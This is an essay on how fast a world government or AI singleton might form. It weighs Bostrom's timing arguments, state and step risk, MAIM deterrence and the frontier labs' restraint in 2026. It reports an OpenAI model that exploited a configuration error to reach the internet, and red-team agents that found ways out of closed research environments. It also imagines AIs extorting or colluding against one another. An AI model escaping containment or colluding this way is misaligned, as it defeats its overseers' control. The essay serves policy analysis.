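*Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon, 2005) disputes Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt helped to found constructivism, which holds that people make and remake states' identities and interests through what they believe and do, and he coined its best-known slogan, that anarchy is what states make of it. Shannon argues that, for a constructivist, history can move backwards as well as forwards, and a world state is possible but not inevitable. Calling it inevitable also distracts from the question of which conditions and choices would bring it about.

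Wendt's original article had partly anticipated this. He wrote that people choose the path and are responsible for what life is like along the way, even though the end is the same whatever they choose. In his reply to Shannon, *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005), he defended teleological thinking by arguing that it makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder the final outcome, gives them hope that a world state will one day exist, and encourages the belief that societies, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

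This answers the charge that belief in a fixed end makes people passive, but it doesn't show that the end is fixed. The last ground counts against a fixed end, because societies that can decide their own fate could presumably decide against a world state.

By his 2015 talk, Wendt still thought a world state inevitable, but he had come to believe that this was partly because it is desirable. Even if every country became a peaceful liberal democracy, each would keep the right to decide alone that its security required killing foreigners. He thinks this conflicts with the democratic principle that power should be accountable to the people it affects. Iraqis, for example, had no say in the American decision to invade their country and no redress afterwards. He expects this contradiction to push the world from peace among democracies to a world state. But if the last step depends on persuading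 people, his view is closer to Shannon's than he admits, because enough people might decide that they owe accountability only to their fellow citizens.

Wendt used Deudney's work on nuclear weapons, but Deudney doesn't accept Wendt's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports that Deudney now considers a hierarchical world state impractical and proposes a federal system in which states restrain one another through mutual obligations. If such a system could last, a world state would not be the only stable outcome.

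*The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations, argues that theories like Wendt's face a more general problem, which political scientists call path dependence: early events limit which outcomes remain possible later. The United Nations is an example. Its founders drafted the Charter quickly in 1945 and gave five countries a veto in the Security Council. Those five can also block any amendment, and eighty years later the same five seats still carry the veto. If a world state grew out of the United Nations, it might inherit a distribution of power that reflected who had won a war in 1945.

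Wendt himself advises states to accept international law early to get the best deal in the emerging global constitution. This advice makes sense only if the constitution's terms depend on how and when it forms. His theory predicts that one authority will control violence and that everyone will have equal standing before it, but not who will hold office, how rich each region will be, or whose laws will apply when customs conflict. So even if his prediction is right, speed could affect most of what people would want to know about the outcome.

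His mechanism also requires subjects who can cause trouble. A human empire that withholds recognition has a harder time holding power because it can face rebels, strikers and soldiers who refuse to shoot. A singleton whose police were machines built to obey would face far less resistance. A machine ruler might not want anyone's recognition either, in which case Hegel's point about the worthlessness of forced respect would not apply. And if it killed everyone on coming to power, the struggle for recognition would end without producing a world state of Wendt's kind. The argument is reasonably strong for singletons that depend on human soldiers and officials, but offers very little reassurance about others.

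### What delay costs

Another reason to think speed hardly matters is that a delay may do very little harm compared with the risk of never arriving. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes this argument about the technology needed to settle the universe.

He begins with a seemingly overwhelming case for haste. Stars are burning fuel that could support life, so any delay in using it is a loss. His conservative estimate, which assumes the settlers are ordinary biological humans, is that each second of delay in colonising the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10^14 potential human lives.

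But galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can speed up or slow down progress only by years or decades. A delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concludes that for a utilitarian who counts possible future lives, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is 10 million years. By the same calculation, cutting the risk by two millionths of a percentage point would be worth a delay of 20 years.

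For someone who holds this view, the arrival date itself hardly matters. Speed can still matter a great deal, because a fast path may be more or less likely than a slow one to end well. A permanent and brutal singleton could waste almost as much of the future as extinction would, so a small improvement in the singleton's character could also justify a long delay. This conclusion depends on giving possible people the same weight as living ones. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would judge a delay of a few decades very differently.

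### Who rules, and on what terms

Because speed affects who wins, it also affects whose values the singleton starts with. If a laboratory's machine takes control in a week, it will have whatever aims its builders had given it by then, on purpose or by mistake. A union of forty countries that takes twenty years to form will contain forty sets of laws, courts and opposition parties. But a slow transition doesn't guarantee good values, since a large alliance of dictatorships could win a long contest. It's also possible that a small group that won quickly might hand power to an elected assembly.

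Speed also affects whether the losers can bargain. Bostrom suggests that a singleton formed before a decisive technology is developed could share the benefits more equally, which makes sense because nobody yet knows who will win. Suppose two states have an even chance of developing a technology that would give the winner 99 per cent of the world's wealth and leave the other with 1 per cent. If each state values its wealth at the square root of its percentage share, so that each additional unit is worth less than the one before, the gamble is worth about 5.5 to each and a guaranteed half is worth about 7.1. Both would prefer an equal split, and each would accept any guaranteed share above about 30 per cent. Once one of them has succeeded, the winner has no selfish reason to share.

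The best time to agree is therefore after people have understood the stakes but before they can tell who will win. A gradual transition gives them time to negotiate, but it may also reveal the likely winner years ahead. A sudden one keeps everyone uncertain about the winner until the end but leaves no time to negotiate once it starts, so people would have to agree beforehand.

A singleton that forms quickly may need more force to stay in power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's worry that a world government without enough social cohesion would have to rely on authoritarian methods. Trust and shared institutions usually take generations to grow, so a government that formed in ten years would have much less of both than one that took a century. A fast takeover might still be less violent, because a rival with no chance of winning may surrender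 without a fight, while two nearly equal powers could fight for decades.

Slowness also gives people a chance to discover mistakes while they can still correct them. The thirteen American states adopted the Articles of Confederation in 1781, found that their new congress couldn't raise taxes, and by 1789 had replaced the Articles with the present constitution. They could do this because they had watched the first version fail and the states still held most of the power. If a singleton forms within a week, its first serious failure may appear only once nobody can replace the singleton.

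Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a case that combines most of these problems. If AI improves quickly and far enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. A company or government agency would then make decisions for the whole world under rules written for running a research project. The note proposes that such rule should be interim and time-bound, so that whoever is in charge at the start doesn't settle the permanent arrangements.

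It would be difficult to make the interim rulers leave. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for at most six months, and for about three centuries they generally stood down. But in 44 BC Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. Other magistrates, armies and great families could have made trouble for the earlier dictators if they had stayed. An AGI project that had outgrown every rival would face no such pressure. A time limit would be more credible if outsiders controlled something the project needed, such as its chips or power stations, or if the machines stopped taking the project's orders on a fixed date. Outsiders would also need a way to check that nobody had changed the date.

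Even a time limit that worked wouldn't stop an interim government from making irreversible decisions before the limit expired. It could give away the solar system's resources, redesign its citizens' preferences or destroy a culture within a year. To keep later choices open, it would also have to avoid decisions its successors couldn't reverse. Some of those decisions might be urgent, and somebody would have to judge which ones were.

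### Singletons formed by agreement

Cotton-Barratt asks whether speed matters for a cooperative singleton. The question applies to the terms of the agreement as well as to whether the singleton arrives first. It isn't obvious that speed affects the terms, since the parties have to consent to them whenever the agreement is made.

Speed probably does change what the singleton is like, because the terms each party will accept depend on what it could get without a deal. In Hoffman's example, an AI that surrenders in return for influence over the winner's goals gets up to 30 per cent because it starts with 30 per cent of the resources. In Davidson's model of accelerating growth, a leader that starts with 60 per cent of combined output has 86 per cent by the time its output has grown tenfold. If the parties share power in proportion to output, a treaty signed at the start would give the follower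 40 per cent, and one signed after the tenfold growth would give it 14 per cent. Either treaty would create a cooperative singleton, but life for the follower's citizens would be very different under each.

The leader might therefore prefer to wait, while the follower would want to sign quickly. The leader might still sign early if it doubted its own forecast, feared a war in the meantime, or valued a secure 60 per cent more than a risky 86. A late agreement is most attractive to a leader that is sure of its lead and doesn't expect an attack, which is also when the follower has least to offer.

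Arriving early is also different from negotiating quickly. The parties to a cooperative singleton have to write rules that cover the major features of the world, check that the others are complying, and agree on who can amend the rules. Rushing could produce a flawed treaty that is hard to change, like the United Nations Charter. So the follower would do best to start early and take its time, which is possible only if nobody else is about to win outright.

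Speed matters least when the parties have stable bargaining positions and already want similar things. Two equal blocs with the same forecasts and no fear of surprise could sign much the same treaty in 2060 as in 2030.

### State risk and step risk

Deciding how long to wait means comparing two kinds of danger, which Bostrom named state risk and step risk in *Superintelligence*. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Each year with no defence against asteroids carries some chance of a large impact, and each year of hostility between nuclear powers carries some chance of war. Step risk is the danger in making a particular transition, however long the world waits beforehand. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the chance of stepping on a mine.

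A singleton could end some state risks, such as wars between great powers. Forming it is a step that might fail because a war breaks out or a machine kills its makers. If waiting made the step safer, people would have to weigh that gain against the state risk they faced in the meantime.

Suppose the transition carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction if it happens now and 10 per cent if it happens in 20 years, after more research and preparation. Suppose too that each year of waiting carries a 0.2 per cent chance of an unrelated extinction. Going now gives a survival probability of 80 per cent. Waiting gives

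0.9 × 0.998^20 ≈ 0.86

or 86 per cent, so waiting is better. The answer changes if the state risk is high enough. The two options are equal when the yearly state risk is about 0.6 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.994^20 is about 0.80. At 1 per cent a year, waiting gives only a 74 per cent chance of survival.

The example assumes that people use the 20 years well. If the step risk stays at 20 per cent because nobody does the research, waiting at a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year reduces the chance of survival from 80 to 77 per cent. Delay is worthwhile only if the transition becomes safer in the meantime.

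Survival is also too crude a measure for singletons, since some would be hardly better than extinction. Suppose that, if people survive the transition, the chance that the singleton is good is 50 per cent if the transition happens now and 60 per cent if it follows 20 years of negotiation. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 40 per cent now and about 52 per cent later. Waiting is now the better option until state risk reaches about 1.5 per cent a year, rather than 0.6 per cent. So if a slower transition tends to give people better government as well as a better chance of survival, a longer or more dangerous wait becomes acceptable.

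### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches a conclusion that looks surprising given his *Astronomical Waste*. The main reason for the difference is that it takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only what happens to people who already exist. It therefore leaves out the lives that might fill distant galaxies and gives great weight to the deaths of living people during any delay.

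He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ageing, which kills most people if nothing else does. In a simple version of the argument, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence worked out well and could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might expect about 1,400 years, because young adults so seldom die. Building it then raises the average person's life expectancy as long as

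(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

where *p* is the probability that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

That figure assumes that each extra year is equally valuable. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the acceptable risk would fall to about 83 per cent. The figure also assumes a choice between now and never. Bostrom's fuller models cover the more realistic choice between now and later. They allow for progress in safety, a preference for sooner over later, improvements in the quality of life, and additional years being worth less and less. Even then, high risks are often worth accepting on his premise, and giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours moving sooner still. For many settings of the models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to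 harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

In the worked example, the same forecast favours haste if the aim is for people alive today to survive, and patience if the aim is for humanity to survive. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of those alive. For someone alive today, ordinary mortality acts much like an additional state risk, and at 0.75 per cent a year it alone exceeds the 0.6 per cent break-even. A randomly chosen person has an 80 per cent chance of living through a transition that happens now. If the transition happens 20 years later, that chance falls to about 74 per cent, although humanity's chance of surviving rises to 86 per cent.

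The best delay also depends on how quickly waiting makes the transition safer. The table below uses a simpler model than Bostrom's, in which the step risk starts at 20 per cent and halves at regular intervals, and the state risk is 0.2 per cent a year. One column gives the delay that maximises the chance that humanity survives, and the other gives the delay that maximises the chance that a randomly chosen living person does.

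| Time for step risk to halve | Best delay for humanity's survival | Best delay for a living person's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 5 years | 19 years | 8 years |
| 20 years | 37 years | None |

The views differ most when safety improves slowly. When it improves quickly, even people who care only about their own survival should want to wait several years. This helps explain Bostrom's advice to pause late. Researchers can probably learn more in a year of studying a finished system than in a year of guessing what it will be like, so a pause then should reduce the risk faster.

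His premise is easy to dispute. Many people would give up part of their lives so that their children and grandchildren could live, and very few would think that human extinction mattered only because it killed eight billion people. So someone could accept every number in the models and still reject haste. Others might object to imposing the gamble at all, because a patient can refuse risky surgery, but nobody else can refuse the risk if one company builds a superintelligence.

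Another weakness is that people gain the 1,400 years only if whoever controls the superintelligence shares the cure. A singleton that kept it for a ruling family would leave most people with the 40 years they already had, or fewer. If the chance of the benefits reaching everyone is only one in four, and people otherwise live out their normal lives, average life expectancy after a successful transition falls from 1,400 years to 380. By the simple inequality, going ahead would still be better at any risk below about 89 per cent. But raising the chance of sharing to three in four would increase that life expectancy to 1,060 years, which would be worth many years of delay even on the person-affecting view.

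Bostrom's late pause also requires a lead. A project six months ahead of its rivals can pause for three or four months and stay ahead, but one that is a week ahead would lose its lead almost at once. Without an agreement that also binds its rivals, the leader may have to choose between pausing to make its launch safer and launching first.

### A delay until 2040

By contrast, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, proposed in 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040.

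With a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year, waiting 14 years reduces humanity's chance of survival by less than 3 per cent. If the step risk is 20 per cent now, the delay improves that chance overall if the step risk falls below about 17.7 per cent by 2040. That is a small reduction for 14 years of work. To improve a living person's chance of survival, with ordinary deaths included, the step risk would have to fall below about 8.6 per cent. That is much harder, but it would require the risk to halve only about every 11 or 12 years.

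The case for the delay is weaker if superintelligence would not have arrived before the late 2030s anyway, since the delay would then add little time. It is also weaker if work to reduce the risk can't begin until the dangerous systems exist, because waiting with nothing new to study would leave most of the step risk unchanged.

A worldwide delay would also have to be enforced against everyone who might gain by breaking it. Inspectors would need access to large computing centres in every country, and somebody would need the power to shut down a project even if its government protected it. An authority able to do this for 14 years would not control taxation or territory, so it would fall short of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but it would control the technology most likely to produce one. States that had spent 14 years building this authority and learning to trust it with inspections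 and force might find it easier to give it more powers than to dissolve it, so a delay meant to block a fast path to a singleton could begin a slower one.

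## What an unused faster path does to slower ones

A worldwide agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040 would leave what may be the fastest path to a singleton unused for 14 years. Slower paths would face no competition from superintelligence during that time, but this would help them little if they need longer than 14 years or if somebody breaks the agreement partway through.

Suppose that a slower path needs 20 years and will certainly succeed unless another singleton forms first. Suppose also that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody takes the faster path and succeeds. The slower path finishes only if 20 years in a row pass without that happening, and the probability of this is

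0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

or 36 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the slower path finishes with a probability of 82 per cent.

| Yearly chance that somebody succeeds on the faster path | Slower path needs 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 60% | 36% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

The faster path starts out unused in every row of this small table. Cotton-Barratt was right that slower paths then become relevant again, but their chance of finishing ranges from 13 to 90 per cent across the rows. Halving the yearly chance that someone uses the faster path helps a slower path about as much as halving the time it needs, which matters when dividing effort between lowering that chance and speeding up the slower path.

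### Why nobody takes the faster path

Sometimes nobody knows that the faster path exists. Slower paths are then safe until somebody discovers it, and their supporters get no warning. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, so several groups can find the faster path at once. But there may also be no faster path. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a quick path exists and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody finds and completes it. The chance that somebody completes it in the first year is 5 per cent, as before, but the 20-year path now finishes with a probability of 56 per cent, because there may be no quick path to overtake it. If nobody has completed a quick path after 20 years, the chance that one exists has fallen from 50 to 11 per cent.

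Sometimes people know about the faster path and could take it, but decline. The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is the best-known candidate. The slower path then depends on the least restrained party. If five governments each have a 1 per cent chance a year of changing their minds and succeeding, independently of one another, the 20-year path has only a 37 per cent chance of not being overtaken, compared with 82 per cent if there is one such government. If a single government holds five elections in that time, each with a 10 per cent chance of bringing in somebody who would take the faster path, the slower path's chance is 59 per cent. A refusal protects slower paths best when few parties could take the faster one and their reasons for refusing would survive a change of government.

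Blocking a faster path can stop people who would never have declined to take it, but only while the blocking continues. Hoffman thinks AIs might combine to suppress a leading project, either because they want the world to stay multipolar or because each hopes to form a singleton itself later. In a reply to a reader, he imagines a few big firms that rent out weak AI assistants to everybody. Any firm could gain by putting all its resources into one powerful machine, but the other firms' assistants watch it and would together stop it. This arrangement might last for a very long time, but if the watching ever lapsed, every firm would be free to try immediately.

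Finally, the faster path may be too expensive for now. If its cost is falling, this reason gives slower paths the least lasting protection. Suppose the yearly chance that somebody takes the faster path starts at 1 per cent and doubles every five years as it gets cheaper. The 20-year path then has a 46 per cent chance of finishing, and a 25-year path would have only about 19 per cent. A falling cost does give some warning, so people can use the early years to prepare to block the faster path. The reasons can also overlap. A government that finds conquest both repugnant and unaffordable won't attempt it just because the price has dropped.

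### Blocking the leading project

Hoffman lists three possible effects of suppressing a project that would probably have produced a singleton. A path that is nominally slower but harder to detect or suppress may become the fastest feasible one. The same process may still produce a singleton, but later. Or other AI projects may catch up enough that no singleton forms.

Suppose that an AI project run in the open would produce a singleton in 2035, a secret project would do so in 2040, and a federation would form in 2060. If regulators close the open project, the secret one wins. The federation still loses, though it is now 20 years behind the front-runner instead of 25, and the world gets a singleton built in secret, where nobody could check its makers' work. If regulators only delay the open project until 2039, it still wins and produces the same singleton four years later.

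The federation benefits only if the delay lets enough other projects catch up that none of them can dominate. But several projects then have roughly the capabilities the leader had, so if one of them later finds a way to pull ahead, the federation depends on more parties declining to use it.

Hoffman adds that an attempt at suppression may fail at first and cause the threatened project to rush and neglect safety. Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance a year of producing a singleton, and one in five such singletons would kill everyone. Its opponents try to shut it down, with a 40 per cent chance of success. If they fail, the project doubles its yearly chance to 10 per cent and drops its safety work, so two in five of its singletons would kill everyone. Over 20 years, the attempt raises the slower path's chance from 36 to 47 per cent, so a person who looked only at that path would approve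 of it. But the attempt also raises the chance that everyone dies from 13 to 21 per cent.

Spying might frighten the leader less than an attack would. A rival can shrink the lead by copying the leader's algorithms, and Hoffman thinks this could be enough to prevent a singleton. But copying them also brings the rival closer to forming its own singleton.

### How an unused path still affects events

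Hoffman points out that anyone forecasting what will happen to a burning building has to consider the firefighters, and that knowing what the fire would do without them helps predict what they will do. Similarly, a path that nobody follows can explain much of what people do.

An unused faster path can also come back into use, sometimes in a more dangerous form, because its inputs have accumulated. Suppose a treaty blocks a path through AI for 15 years but leaves people free to make better chips for other purposes. If the same money buys twice as much computing every two and a half years, it buys 64 times as much by the end. A project whose computing would have cost $64 billion when the treaty began would cost $1 billion when it lapsed, and far more parties could afford it. The first working program could also run immediately on a huge stock of existing machines, which researchers call a hardware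 overhang. In a comment that Hoffman copied under his essay, Yudkowsky mentions that such an overhang might let an AI gain expertise in a new field very fast. Such a ban would postpone the path's arrival date but shorten its transition duration, giving rivals less time to respond.

Inputs can also decay. When the United States began refurbishing some of its nuclear warheads around 2000, it had lost much of the knowledge needed to make a classified material called Fogbank, and its engineers took years to relearn it. A ban that dispersed the research teams and closed the chip factories might leave anyone who later resumed the work with nearly as much to do as before.

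An unused path also affects negotiations. Suppose a state values ruling the world at 100 and its present position at 50. An attempt at conquest would succeed 80 per cent of the time, and if it failed, the state would keep its present position. Either way, the state would lose 35 in the fighting. An attempt is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 35, or 55. The state has no reason to join a federation that offers it less than 55, so the other members have to offer it at least five more than its present position is worth, even if it never attacks. Hoffman describes a harsher version among AIs, in which a strong one extorts cooperation from weaker ones by threatening to seize their resources. The victims keep more than they would after an attack, but the strongest AI gains most in the long run. The threat of conquest may also speed up a slower path, if states that fear it federate sooner for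 protection.

Fear of the path can also start a race, even among parties who doubt that the path would work. The less they have to give up to race, the more doubt they can have and still race. Take again the two powers that valued control of the world at 100 and their present shares at 60, and that each had to give up 35 to race. Let *s* be the chance that racing puts somebody in control, whether one power races or both. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Compared with staying out, a power gains 40*s* − 35 by starting a race that its rival doesn't join, which is positive only if *s* is above 87.5 per cent. It gains 50*s* − 35 by joining a race that its rival has already started, which is positive if *s* is above 70 per cent.

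A power that puts the chance at 80 per cent would therefore never start the race but would join it in self-defence. One that puts it at 50 per cent should stay out even if its rival races. So Hoffman's point that a single believer can draw in all the doubters holds here only for mild doubters. But if racing cost 5 instead of 35, joining would be worthwhile at any chance above 10 per cent, so a rumour can start a race most easily when the cost of entry is low.

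### Brain emulation, human enhancement and machine learning

Whole brain emulation and human enhancement are two slower technologies that show how much can depend on holding back a faster one. Whole brain emulation would scan the structure of a particular person's brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't make a working simulation. Human enhancement includes drugs, implants and the selection of embryos for intelligence. Even if embryo selection worked well, the children would need at least 20 years to grow up.

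Neither technology is a path to a singleton by itself, but either could be part of one. Copies of one loyal official could staff a world government, or an unusually able generation of diplomats might negotiate a federation. Both would probably come too late if machine learning led to a singleton at its present pace. In the example above, if the yearly chance of a faster singleton is 5 per cent, the selected children have a 36 per cent chance of reaching adulthood before one forms. If they need 30 years to reach positions of influence, their chance of doing so in time falls to 21 per cent. With a yearly chance of 1 per cent, it would be 74 per cent over the same 30 years. So anyone who hopes that enhanced people will design the singleton has to worry first about what holds machine learning back. This fits Hoffman's narrower claim that one can ignore the slower path until something impedes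 the faster one.

The technologies can also affect one another. In a comment on Hoffman's essay, Jessica Taylor describes a small group that uses a large lead in AI to invent nanotechnology, copy a human brain and run the copy at great speed. In that case, emulation would arrive because the faster technology had succeeded. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warns that backing emulation could also speed up AI, because partial results from emulation research could help people build AI modelled loosely on the brain before any emulation is ready.

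The proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, would link the two more directly. It calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as human capabilities grow. Enhancing people would then raise the limit on AI, so the slower pace of human enhancement would partly determine how fast AI could advance.

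### What detection and verification add

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody makes a serious attempt on the faster path, and every attempt succeeds unless someone stops it. If inspectors stop half of all attempts, the yearly chance of a success falls to 2.5 per cent, and the 20-year path's chance of finishing first rises from 36 to 60 per cent. If they stop four in five, it rises to 82 per cent.

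Detection helps only if it comes early enough for others to act. A project that needs a giant computing centre with its own power supply is visible for months or years, whereas a better algorithm in somebody's notebook leaves almost nothing to inspect. Inspection can therefore push ambitious people towards paths that are slower but easier to hide, which contributes to the first effect on Hoffman's list.

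Verification, by contrast, lets a party prove that it isn't making an attempt. In the earlier example, each of two powers would race if it thought the chance that the other was racing was above three in eight. If inspectors could lower that estimate from one half to one fifth, they would prevent the race even without the power to stop a project.

But frequent false alarms could undo this. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival starts a secret project in a given year, and that the inspectors detect 80 per cent of such projects but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. Only about 30 per cent of alarms would then be real. A government that answered every alarm with an attack or a race of its own would usually be responding to a project that didn't exist.

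### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also deter each other from taking the faster path by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. According to AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the paper, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of it. If it keeps control, it can undermine their security, and if it loses control, everyone's security is at risk. Its rivals would therefore probably threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat alone might be enough to deter it.

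The methods range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on computing centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist, not as a recommendation to attack anyone. The paper contrasts it with calls for one state to seize a monopoly through superintelligence, and with the idea that a single group might use advanced AI to destroy everybody's AI chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees another advantage in mutual deterrence because it slows both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow the other while speeding itself up.

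According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence requires that the forbidden activity be clearly defined and possible to monitor, and that the side making the threat be able and willing to carry it out. Security at the main projects must be good enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the technology, yet poor enough for rival states to observe the work and interfere. Large training runs might be fairly easy to sabotage, but governments are slow and may not develop the methods in time.

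It is also unclear whether sabotage would keep working. If ten projects in succession try to build superintelligence over 20 years, and sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is only a 35 per cent chance that all ten fail. That is roughly equivalent to a 5 per cent chance each year that a project succeeds.

The LessWrong essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* calls the idea of MAIM demonstrably false because it leads to no Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy). The essay also argues that uncertainty about how MAIM would work makes miscalculation more likely.

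The claim that there is no equilibrium seems too strong. Suppose a state's present position is worth 60 to it and superintelligence would raise that to 100. If sabotage stops a project nine times in ten, the expected gain from building is 0.1 × 40, or 4, so a project that costs 10 isn't worth starting. Suppose also that the rival would lose 60 if the project succeeded. Sabotage reduces its expected loss by 54, so it has reason to carry out its threat if it expects to lose less than that from retaliation. Neither side would then gain by changing its plans alone. But the equilibrium is fragile, because if sabotage works only half the time, the expected gain from building is 20 and the state goes ahead.

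The fear of miscalculation is harder to answer, and better technology could make it worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that improved surveillance and defences may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects became very resistant to sabotage and cyberattack, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, and each side would have to choose between starting a war and letting its rival finish. The paper calls deterrence that relies only on missile strikes dangerously unstable.

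Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, superpowers will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and the useful question is how to make those threats less dangerous. But their premise requires the superpower to recognise what its rival is doing, and if the rival builds its lead gradually through trade and investment, there might never be an obvious moment to strike.

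### Restraint in 2026

In 2026, frontier AI companies began to talk openly about holding back. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies and countries faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools, then lacking, to slow everyone together. By August, the frontier looked almost paused to Siegler (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026), though he noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

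On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI progress. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He asks companies to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, as some banks do with supervisors, because otherwise nobody can verify a promise to slow down. Coordination among companies in democracies would follow, and then with authoritarian governments as far as possible. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

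Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Trump's refusal, at least, came from a government that was itself afraid of losing a race.

The pauses that followed were short. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed research environments. The agents found several, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. The company has since said that the pause had "a real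 competitive cost". But outsiders couldn't easily have checked when the pause ended. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI announced the resumption in late October, about three weeks after it happened.

Anthropic delayed for longer, without an incident to prompt it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's 30 November announcement that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

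*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, so only the company's own documents show that there was a delay. It adds that Anthropic put new models on sale in September and November. The prospectus for Anthropic's October share offering also disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blogger accepts this as evidence that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. *AI #196*, Zvi's newsletter from late November, also mentions new models from OpenAI and Google.

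A single six-week delay matters a lot to a company whose rivals are a few months behind, but it barely changes a slower path's chance. If the yearly chance of a singleton through machine learning were 5 per cent and fell to zero for those six weeks, the 20-year path's chance would rise by about a fifth of a percentage point. A recurring delay would have a larger effect. Amodei also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one. If each generation took six months and the full wait were added to that, progress would take a third to a half longer. The yearly chance might then fall from 5 per cent to about 3.5, and the slower path's chance would rise from 36 to roughly 50 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, since companies could keep using their older models during the wait.

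No such law exists. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, eleven weeks had passed between Amodei's first essay and 2 December without new laws or real enforcement. In the meantime, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting rules that only large companies could afford. That motive is possible, but the companies also have an honest reason to ask for a law, because a company that slows down alone loses ground. OpenAI complains that it makes its safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

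So far, the laboratories' restraint matches Hoffman's case of the same process continuing more slowly, since none of them has abandoned the path. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project, which proposed the delay until 2040, disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much too short for that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the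 United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down. By Amodei's estimate, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so this fallback would gain a year at most unless it slowed China.

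## A test case: the American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Only the United States had the atomic bomb from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Some people wanted the United States to use the bomb, or threaten to use it, to bring the world under one authority, but the American government never tried this. Others tried to negotiate international control of atomic energy and failed. The period is therefore an example of a slow path failing while a faster one went unused.

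The monopoly years also test the premise that might rescue Hoffman's claim, which is that a party will try any path that is likely to succeed and worth its downsides. That premise would be doubtful if the United States could have taken control of the world with acceptable downsides but chose not to.

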